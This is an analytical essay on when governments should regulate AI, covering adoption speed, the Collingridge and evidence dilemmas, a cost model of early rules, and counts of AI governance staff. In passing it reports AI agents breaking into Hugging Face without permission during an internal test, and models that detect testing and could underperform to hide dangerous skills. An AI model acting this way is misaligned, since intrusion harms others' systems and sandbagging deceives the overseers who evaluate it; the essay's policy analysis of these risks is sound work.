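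Adoption could also speed up. The estimate of 23 per cent for visual tasks, from a 2024 study of computer vision, assumed that each firm paid for its own system. If suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, up to 88 per cent would be worth automating, and today's general-purpose models are already sold in roughly this way. More capable agents might do some of the reorganising too. The forty years that electricity took is therefore not a reliable forecast for AI, though nothing in the adoption data so far suggests that most firms will reorganise within two or three years.

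### Risks that arise before adoption

Slow adoption gives governments more time to deal only with the effects of AI that depend on adoption. An AI developer's staff can use a new model before anyone else, without negotiating a contract or waiting for a regulator, and much of their work is writing software, which is what the models do best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. During those 15 months, most American firms didn't use AI.

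The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. Anthropic warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. That could happen inside a developer before any hospital or bank adopts such a system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also came from an internal test.

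Many important decisions also come before adoption, including how to train a model, how well to protect its weights and whether to publish them. A government that waits until a model is in wide use can no longer influence those decisions for that model.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. They argue that a very capable model has little power until someone connects it to other systems, so they reject the idea of a critical point in development after which people can't stay in control.

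The distinction is useful, but a developer that gives thousands of agents computers, credentials and internet access has already given them some power. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this is deployment, even though it happens inside one company. Slow adoption of AI by other firms does not limit this deployment.

Slow adoption may also slow progress in AI laboratories if advanced AI has to learn from years of use in hospitals and law firms. If it can learn what it needs from code, simulations and its own output, its capabilities can advance much faster than adoption. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that which of these is true is a central disagreement between people who expect slow change and those who expect fast change.

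Recent evidence is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and the company didn't have to wait for other firms to reorganise. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, though they suggest that judgement is still a bottleneck inside laboratories.

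The two main proponents of the slow view don't claim that slow diffusion leaves more time to deal with deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) took up their question of whether AI is normal, and accepted their account of the labour market but not their optimism about risks. They replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their argument about slow diffusion concerns economic effects, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

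### Obstacles between a dangerous model and harm

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about misuse because of a different set of bottlenecks. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

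Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws, which anyone can download, have outperformed people for years. These tools helped cybersecurity defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to invest mainly in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider limits on who can have powerful models brittle, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat those limits. Barnett also worries about training becoming cheaper, but concludes that governments should secure the means to impose restraints sooner.

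The argument is strongest for biology, where an attacker has to obtain physical things, and weaker for hacking, because the targets are already online. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and face real risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan's two arguments are also in tension here. Attackers can skip the organisational adoption that makes diffusion slow, but defenders such as hospitals have to buy new security tools, train staff and replace old systems that they can't patch. If open models bring attackers each new capability within months, slow diffusion among defenders leaves less time to prepare. Public funding could narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming.

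### How adoption makes rules harder to introduce

Waiting also makes a rule more disruptive to introduce. Barnett lists dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the means to restrain it, and dependence affects ordinary regulation too. Suppose hospitals start using AI to draft discharge letters. In the first year, a rule that a doctor must rewrite every letter would add little work, because doctors still write most of them. Ten years later, hospitals may have cut the staff time that the rule requires. Hospital managers and the software's supplier will then oppose it.

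The strength of this lock-in depends on the stage of adoption. A factory owner who had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor could have changed it back, but one who had rebuilt the factory around many small motors would have had to rebuild it again. A technology therefore becomes hardest to give up at the stage that brings the largest productivity gains.

The small number of suppliers adds to the problem. According to the Brookings briefing, a few companies provide much of the cloud computing and many of the underlying models, and firms find it costly to switch. *The last mile problem in AI* warns that some markets may support only one provider, because spreading development costs over many customers makes the largest supplier the cheapest. A regulator could inspect one company more easily than fifty, but it couldn't credibly threaten to shut that company down if every clinic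 in the country relied on it.

With AI used about three hours a week, most workplaces could probably still adjust to new rules without much trouble. This is a reason to write the rules for workplace AI early, even if the large effects are decades away.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a danger in writing rules too early, because regulation creates categories that can lock in business models before anyone knows which uses will matter. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it covers both software that refuses claims and software that only reads scanned forms.

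Adoption can also create support for rules. When the US aviation regulator set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, drone use grew rapidly because businesses knew what the law allowed. Firms that depend on AI will probably fight rules that remove a product they use, but they may welcome rules that settle who pays when it fails. Workers harmed by adoption may also demand rules. Delay therefore hurts the chances of bans and strict limits more than those of liability rules or safety standards.

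### How much time each policy area has

Public services can go wrong whether governments adopt AI quickly or slowly. New York City launched a chatbot with too little testing, and it told businesses to break the law. But when governments wait, people take their questions about taxes and welfare to commercial chatbots, which public bodies have much less control over.

Bick and Blandin's data on firms show that richer countries use AI more and are pulling further ahead, although poorer countries eventually caught up in using most earlier technologies. Even if poorer countries catch up in using AI, they may not gain influence over it, because early adopters may already have settled the technical standards and had products built around their languages. In 2025, English accounted for 88 per cent of the models on Hugging Face with a language label.

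The times below are rough judgements from this evidence.

| Policy area | What adoption speed implies | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Effects spread as firms reorganise, and total employment shows no clear effect yet | Probably ten years or more for the workforce as a whole; much less for young workers in exposed jobs |
| Public services | Agencies can test AI before relying on it, but the public already uses commercial chatbots | Probably several years, and less where an agency is about to commit to one supplier |
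| Frontier development | Slow adoption elsewhere adds little time, because developers use their own models first | The length of the control window, which could be about a year or several decades |
| International access | Poorer countries can catch up in use later, but early adopters shape standards and supply | Decades to catch up in use; perhaps only a few years to influence standards |

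## Whether to act before the evidence is clear

A short window is a reason to act early only if acting early helps. Lawmakers who act early may write the wrong rule, because no one yet knows much about the harm it should prevent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know it has or will have them while they can still change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough about the effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol.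 Those effects are now obvious, but so much depends on cars that changing them is hard.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into the economy. The same process makes the technology hard to change, so a government that waits to learn more loses some of its ability to act on what it learns.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting was hopeless, so he concentrated on making decisions easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can quickly find out that it was wrong, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. He also recommended keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that still work when somebody makes a mistake, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge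 and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

The preference for small units conflicts with Barnett's plan to keep AI chips concentrated where governments can monitor them. With many small developers, society would depend less on any one technology, but governments would find it harder to stop all the developers. "Keeping options open" can therefore mean having many small developers or concentrating chips, depending on which option matters most.

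Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. A car maker in 1908 couldn't have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because it didn't know pollution would be the problem. If people really know nothing, Croy argues, they have no more reason to choose a flexible path than any other. He resolves this by arguing that ignorance is rarely complete. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol ones.

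Frontier AI is between those two cases. Nobody knows what models will be able to do in 2030, but researchers can test today's models for dangerous skills, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a large group of agents can do without permission.

### Whether waiting produces the evidence

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), written by 40 experts from around the world, calls much the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make major decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late to act on.

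The phrase comes from an earlier international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes the same report, so the problem was not identified independently in the three documents. The other side of the dilemma, also in the quoted passage, is that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary".

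The UN panel considers the window for agreeing on shared standards of evidence and coordinating global oversight still open, but doesn't estimate when it will close. *AI explained* (Dickinson), a UN News summary of the panel's findings, warns that it may not stay open for long. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising". The panel's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, so it doesn't say what governments should do before the evidence is clear.

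The panel explains why evidence lags behind AI. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and mostly decide which test results to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they get almost perfect scores on a growing number of them. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and could do badly to hide a dangerous skill.

Time alone won't solve these problems. A government that waits two years will know more about what AI has already done to jobs or elections, but it may be no better at predicting what the next model can do. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its suggestions include harder tests that researchers keep updating, more access for independent evaluators, and monitoring of models after release.

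There is also little evidence about which rules work. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and finds that people rarely measure their effects. This weakens the case for waiting, since nobody can learn how well a rule works in practice until someone adopts it.

### What California took from history

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice around the time he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI safety. Their report, *The California Report*, argues that evidence should include more than harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. For AI, governments can also use simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies.

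One comparison the experts make is with tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed it while they emphasised doubt in public. The first federal rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came only in 1966. The experts don't claim that AI companies have the same motives. But the case shows that companies can have clear evidence for years before the government does, and a policy of waiting for proof gives companies a reason to withhold that evidence.

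The comparison with the internet bears more directly on timing. The internet's first designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. A 1976 article recorded 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988, a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day.

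A court convicted Morris, but the network's weaknesses remained. By 2002, so many companies, governments and users depended on it that its flaws were effectively locked in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from this that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely".

The lesson is plausible, but one case can't show how often it holds. The early design also made the internet's benefits possible, and nobody knows whether a more secure network would have spread as widely. The US government was building the early internet itself and could have ordered changes to the design, whereas private companies build frontier AI. The size of the loss is also unclear. The experts say the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but estimate consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

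They mainly propose rules that produce evidence. Developers would disclose how they test and secure their models, and would report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, as well as outside researchers who test models in good faith. These rules deal with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because governments would learn about problems while they could still act on them.

### The case against haste

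In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that people worried about frontier AI tried to do too much with the window of attention that opened after ChatGPT's release. He thinks their efforts may have made the next window harder to use.

Advocates of early AI rules were asking to regulate technology that didn't exist yet. To justify strict rules, they had to describe vivid dangers, and policymakers tended to remember the dangers and forget the caveats. For example, some came away thinking that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence supported. When tests then suggested that the current risk was limited, the people who had emphasised it lost credibility. It is also hard to win support for such rules because companies face the paperwork immediately, while the benefit is preventing a future disaster.

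The campaign's supporters also lost political allies. In Europe, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but ended up defending the whole bill alongside groups whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, smaller companies and academics who favour open models united against SB 1047, and most stayed opposed even after its sponsors made concessions. Leicht expects this opposition to organise faster next time. Some civil society groups also attacked safety testing requirements as a way for the leading developers to capture their regulators.

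He would have used the window to build institutions, especially government AI safety institutes. These attracted much less opposition than binding rules did, and officials may trust their advice when the next window opens.

Events since December 2024 support some of this. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which Leicht had said was in danger, but the US safety institute survived under a new name, CAISI. The defeat of SB 1047 did less damage than he feared, since it led to the expert group's report and to the milder SB 53. Leicht could reply that a milder bill might have passed sooner without the fight.

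The warnings about pathogens also look better supported now than when he wrote. By June 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and OpenAI expected its models soon to be able to help novices create known biological threats. A year later, the United Nations panel still considered the extent of the risk poorly understood. So the people who warned early lost credibility only months before the evidence began to support them, and they still haven't been proved right.

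Leicht concedes that his argument is less persuasive if dangers arrive suddenly, without smaller incidents to warn people first. He also accepts that anyone who believed this was the only chance should have pushed even harder. His advice therefore suits attention windows, which reopen. If the control window closes before the next attention window opens, the political capital that advocates saved will be useless.

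### Bad rules that last

An early rule can also do harm by lasting too long. A review for RAND by Sarma and colleagues lists several ways this could happen. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up, so a badly designed rule may protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Restrictions on open models could leave more power with a few developers, and restrictions on hacking tools could hinder the people who defend computer networks. Some research would never begin, and nobody can count the discoveries it would have produced.

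The rule that lasts may also be too weak. In the tobacco case, weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by the states. Congress could repeat this with AI by rushing through a law that requires little of developers and overrides stricter state laws. People who want strict rules have their own reason to be wary of haste.

### Which policies can wait

People who favour early action often argue that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe. If governments prepare now and it arrives in 2050, they will have hired experts and built testing centres sooner than necessary, but these will still be useful. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument, but point out that it could justify almost any amount of precaution if taken to extremes.

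They recommend different timing for different policies. Security policy should be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines and on what models can do, even before companies release them. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need pre-release access to models and staff who can test them.

Labour policy can mostly respond to changes in jobs and wages as they happen, and the evidence so far supports this. The UN panel cites research that found a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect on employment or wages in Denmark. If Denmark had adopted emergency measures because of the American figures, it might have been responding to a problem it didn't have.

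Even so, governments have to build some things in advance. It takes years to expand retraining programmes or set up benefits that workers can keep when they change jobs. A government that started only after mass layoffs would leave people unprotected when they most needed help. Waiting to observe effects also works only if disruption unfolds over years.

This advice is sensible, although RAND discloses that language models drafted most of the text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The advice relies on governments to notice when the evidence changes, which Sarma and colleagues are cautious about. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

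### Which problems later AI could solve

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a future in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. They ask which problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people intend. If such a system could design a tax code for an automated economy in an afternoon, a researcher who spends 2027 designing one may be wasting the year.

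They discuss four reasons why some problems can't be left for superintelligence to solve. One is that a problem may arise before superintelligence does. AI takeover is the clearest example, since there will be no aligned superintelligence to help align the first one. Another is that an opportunity may close early, as it does when someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

The third reason is precedent. If three legislatures have already copied one definition of frontier AI, a better definition may come too late to replace it, even if its author is far more intelligent. The fourth reason is that some things take time no matter who designs them. A superintelligence might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to negotiate it, ratify it and train inspectors.

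Leaving a problem for later AI to solve is also a bet that the AI will be aligned and that whoever controls it will let others benefit. This makes concentration of power a poor problem to postpone. If one company or government has already used AI to gain control, everyone else would be asking that company or government to help limit its own power.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can pass a rule for frontier AI now or do nothing. Passing the rule leads to a loss of 1 unit, plus another 2 if the window turns out to be long, because the government could have written a better rule later. If the window is short, doing nothing leads to a loss of 10, which the rule would have prevented. Let p be the chance that the window is short.

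The expected cost of acting early is 1 + 2(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. The expected cost of doing nothing is 10p. Acting early is cheaper when

3 − 2p < 10p, so p > 3/12 = 25%.

If the rule prevents the loss only half the time, early action also carries an expected loss of 5p, which brings its total to 3 + 3p. Acting early is then better than waiting only when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A government that is unsure whether its rule would work therefore needs to be considerably more confident that time is short before acting early.

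These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the loss were 100, acting early would be worthwhile at a probability of just 3 per cent, so the argument for precaution can justify almost any early action if the assumed loss is large enough. If the early rule entrenched something that did harm of 10 in a long window, the probability would have to exceed 55 per cent.

The government also has options in between passing a permanent rule and doing nothing. It could pass a rule that is easy to undo, such as one that expires after three years unless lawmakers renew it. Suppose this reduces the extra cost from 2 to 0.5 if the window is long. Or the government could spend 0.5 on monitoring AI and preparing a rule. Suppose that if the window is short, monitoring has a 50% chance of giving enough warning to pass the rule, at a cost of 1. If monitoring fails, the loss is 10. The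 table gives the expected cost of each option.

| Choice | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Monitor and prepare | 1.05 | 1.60 | 2.70 | 3.80 |
| Early rule, easy to undo | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Early rule, permanent | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.80 |

Doing nothing is best when p is below about 11 per cent, monitoring is best from there to about 17 per cent, and the reversible rule is best above that. The permanent rule is never the best option. Credible estimates of the control window run from about a year to several decades, so nobody can say whether p is nearer 20 per cent or 60 per cent, but the reversible rule does well at both.

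It does so partly because the example assumes that flexibility adds no cost, which Croy disputes. At a probability of 20 per cent, the reversible rule would still beat the permanent one if flexibility added up to 1.2 to its cost. At 60 per cent, flexibility could add only up to 0.6. So the government does need a rough forecast to decide how much extra cost to accept for flexibility, as Croy argued.

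Opponents can also repeal a reversible rule. Biden's executive order and his administration's chip export rule were both short-lived. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that opponents repeal the reversible rule before it is needed, and no chance that they repeal the permanent one. The reversible rule then has an expected loss of 1.5 + 2.5p and is better than the permanent one only when p is below a third. If a short window is likely, a government may want to put the most important protections in a statute, which its successor can't cancel with a signature, and the details in regulations, which are easier to update.

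Incident reporting, independent testing and a register of large chip clusters all fit the monitoring row. Little is lost by adopting them if the window is long, and most would be useful for other purposes. But monitoring helps only if someone can act on the warning. If a new statute takes a year to pass and another 18 months to take effect, six months' notice of a dangerous model is of little use. To get the benefit in the table, the government would also need a legal power it could use immediately, such as the FRONTIER Act's proposed power to halt dangerous models.

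## How many people work on AI governance

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 500 people worldwide worked on the non-technical side of AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. About 600 more did technical research on making AI safe. His 2022 estimates were 100 people in non-technical work and 300 in technical research.

All four figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time staff count as one. McAleese's 500 seems to be the closest thing to a worldwide headcount for AI governance. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* still cited it in July 2026 to argue that the field is "comically small".

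### Who is in the 500

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalent staff.

The largest entry is the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and has 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs). GovAI, a British research institute, has 40. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, have 25 each. CSET (a think tank at Georgetown University), Epoch AI and the campaign group Pause AI have 20 each. Together these seven account for 200 FTEs, so a few bad guesses among them could noticeably change the total. The median organisation has eight FTEs.

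McAleese's text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but his table adds up to 45 and 489. The difference is too small to matter and probably arose because he added organisations that readers had suggested without updating the table.

His choice of whom to count matters more. His table lists ten governance FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but has no entry for governance staff at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. He may also have counted too many people at other organisations. Somebody who works at the Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs were relevant to governing advanced AI, and expected the same of broad organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. If a quarter is right for both, the total falls by 30.

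One reader thought McAleese was probably still undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent. His estimates for past years had risen between his two studies, which suggested that he had first missed people already in the field. Applied to governance, that undercount would mean 750 to 1,000 people.

This inference is weaker than it looks. The reader was discussing technical researchers, and McAleese replied that a change of method explained part of the rise. In 2022, he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. In 2025, he assumed that each had always been its current size, which raises the figures for earlier years even if he finds nobody new.

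A better reason to expect an undercount is that McAleese counted only people at organisations he recognised as working on AI safety. Law professors and civil servants elsewhere may do the same work without appearing in his table. For the narrow field he had in mind, about 450 to 1,000 FTEs seems plausible.

### The American count

In 2025, the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, made a separate count for the United States. He found 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

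He also worked from websites and LinkedIn. He classed people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people who worked in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their colleagues did. He included people who appeared to favour some kind of active governance, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe, and left out people who would leave every decision to the companies.

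He also excluded government employees, most professors, technical alignment researchers, and organisations that mainly recruit people, raise money or run conferences. This makes his total of about 258 hard to compare with McAleese's, which includes government bodies.

He left out Epoch AI's 22 staff because they mostly study trends in AI rather than how to govern it. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0. He also left out his own ten staff, whom he expected to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. Both results are consistent with the range of three to four in which he is confident the true ratio lies.

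However, nobody else can easily check the count. He didn't publish the list of people and organisations, because some of them prefer to keep a low profile, though he offered to share it case by case. He also used the result to argue that researchers should move into advocacy, so he had an interest in finding a high ratio.

McAleese's independent table also suggests that advocates are a small minority. He labels 79 of his 489 FTEs as advocacy, or 16 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in the American count, although the two counts cover different organisations and use different labels.

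The two men also disagree about particular organisations. The director counts 12 research positions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, while McAleese counts five FTEs. The director describes the 20 staff of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, as governance researchers, but McAleese classes all 19 people he lists there as technical. Adding the two counts together would count some people twice, and might put the same person in both the technical and the governance field.

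### Government staff in 2026

More recent figures exist for the main public bodies that test or regulate frontier AI.

| Body | McAleese's estimate, 2025 | Figures from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 | About 145 in all, of whom 35 to 40 oversee the most capable models |
| UK AISI | 25 governance, 50 technical | About 100 employees by one report; more than 100 technical staff, plus other teams, by its own account |
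| US CAISI | 10 | Less than a third of AISI's staff |

The European figures come from news reports. Dagens PS's Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official for the total of 145 and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet for an estimate of about 35 people overseeing the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number overseeing these models at 36. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives 37 and identifies the team as A3, one of six units in the AI Office.

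*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Commission was expanding the AI Office by an additional 38 people as enforcement began in August. If all of them had joined the AI safety unit (A3), it would have roughly doubled in size. But a *New York Times* article from late September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the unit at only about 40 people. Either the "additional" staff were mostly people already in the unit, now working under its new powers, or they went to other parts of the office.

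Counting the whole office instead of just the unit would replace McAleese's 50 with 145 and raise his total from 489 to 584. Many of the extra staff work on other parts of the Act, so someone interested only in catastrophic risk might reasonably leave them out.

The unit was also slow to recruit, which Dagens PS attributes largely to rigid EU pay scales that can't compete with what AI companies offer. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

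In Britain, the discrepancy is about who counts as staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express, gives the AI Security Institute roughly 100 employees. The institute's website mentions more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Most of these people test models or do research. McAleese would count them among his 600 technical workers, although a government that wants to enforce a safety rule needs them as much as it needs lawyers.

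AISI will probably grow. It receives £66 million a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. The announcement didn't include a staffing target.

The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. That would give CAISI at most 33 people if AISI has 100, or up to 50 if AISI has closer to 150.

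Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described the centre in November as "tiny". The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), staff had left, and it had no permanent leader. The article puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's figure was a sixth because it included a loan that brought the American budget to about $15 million for the year, while the Associated Press counted only the regular $10 million.

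More money might not fill the posts quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He also said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector.

### Wider definitions

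Both McAleese and the Center for AI Policy's director left out most of the people who deal with AI policy for a living in think tanks, universities, companies and civil services. Nobody seems to have published a count that includes them all, but a few partial figures suggest that the total is several times larger than their counts.

Most of the 3,500 or more federal AI lobbyists in the United States presumably work on other subjects too. If each spent a tenth of their time on AI, they would equal at least 350 full-time workers, more than six times the number of advocates in the American count. Many of these lobbyists, though, work for companies that want fewer rules.

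McAleese found more than 300 academics on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest, up from the 45 he found in 2022. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase probably comes from people who already worked in related fields, such as data protection, adding "AI governance" to their profiles.

A still wider definition would include privacy officers, people who check hiring software for bias, and engineers on standards committees. Their work influences how companies build and use AI. This group must be much larger, since many large companies need someone to look after personal data, but there doesn't appear to be a reliable total.

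Many people can work on AI governance while very few work on a particular topic within it. For example, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance received 1,534 written submissions. A text search reported in the political-will essay found that 518 of them, about a third, contained "cyber". Only 32 mentioned biological risks, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", 15 mentioned "artificial general intelligence", and one mentioned "takeover".

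A word search is a crude measure, because an organisation can worry about losing control of AI without using any of those words, and a submission that uses them may dismiss the risk. Still, the differences are large enough to make it believable that many organisations want a say in AI governance but few focus on the dangers that make people say time is short. Thousands of people work on reducing algorithmic bias, and perhaps a few hundred work on preventing AI from escaping human control.

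People in the wider field could move into the narrower one. A lawyer who has enforced privacy rules for years knows how to investigate a company and may need only a few months to learn what a frontier developer does. The narrow count therefore understates how many people governments could hire for this work.

### Comparisons that help and comparisons that mislead

A headcount of 500 is hard to judge without a comparison. The political-will essay compares the roughly 45 organisations in McAleese's table with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations admitted as observers to the UN climate convention, which is about 87 times as many.

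The comparison is unfair because the two lists have different entry requirements. An observer at the climate talks can represent almost any interest in climate policy, but McAleese included only organisations that he thought made a significant contribution to AI safety. A fairer match for the observers is the 1,534 submissions to the Global Dialogue, which was also open to organisations with all sorts of concerns. There are only about 2.5 climate observers for each submission. This comparison probably overstates the size of the AI field relative to climate, because writing one submission takes less commitment than becoming an accredited observer.

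CSET estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States designed, trained, fine-tuned, scaled or deployed AI systems in March 2026. That is about 2,000 for every researcher or advocate in the American governance count.

But most of those 519,000 probably don't build frontier AI. They include people who might adapt a model to spot fraudulent card payments or forecast a supermarket's stock, so the figure doesn't show how many catastrophic-risk researchers are needed. CSET built its definition because earlier studies had lumped together people who develop AI, people who use it in other jobs, and people whose jobs it may change. Its narrower definition produced a substantially smaller number, as a narrow definition of governance does.

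The staff of the leading companies are a closer comparison. For her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies wouldn't tell her, so she had the business intelligence firm Glass.ai search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

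OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this estimate was too low but again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks, because all its main teams do some safety work. Glass.ai's count was also generous in some ways, since it included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward.

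Six months earlier, McAleese had put Anthropic's technical safety staff at only 40 FTEs. The company was growing quickly, but the threefold difference has more to do with how each count defined safety work. Glass.ai included work such as preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health, while McAleese looked for teams that worked full time on technical safety or on understanding how models work internally.

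Most of these 373 people presumably make models safer rather than write rules for them, so the four companies' total of 11,000 employees is a more useful number for governance. If McAleese's 500 is right, the companies had about 22 employees for every person in the world working on AI governance in the narrow sense. This ratio doesn't show how many people governance needs, because one rule can bind all four companies, and a rule doesn't take longer to write when they hire more engineers.

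McAleese compares the field with large scientific projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he says involved about 3,000 researchers. He suggests that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got these figures from ChatGPT, so they need checking. The comparison suits technical safety better than governance. In governance, other people are often working for the opposite outcome, so the number needed depends partly on how many opponents there are.

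Access to officials is a better measure of that contest. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited in the political-will essay. Industry took part in 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society took part in 12 and academics in one.

This comparison uses the same measure for both sides, in the year that EU negotiators agreed the AI Act. Some of the gap is to be expected, because officials have good reason to meet the companies a law will bind. Meetings also aren't the same as influence, and "civil society" includes groups with no particular interest in catastrophic risk. Still, a seven-to-one difference in meetings is better evidence of an imbalance than the number of people who write software.

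Dagens PS reports that overseeing the most capable models in Europe will probably take more than 150 people. The unit doing this work has 35 to 40, about a quarter of that at most. In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte told the July hearing that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year, ten times its regular budget.

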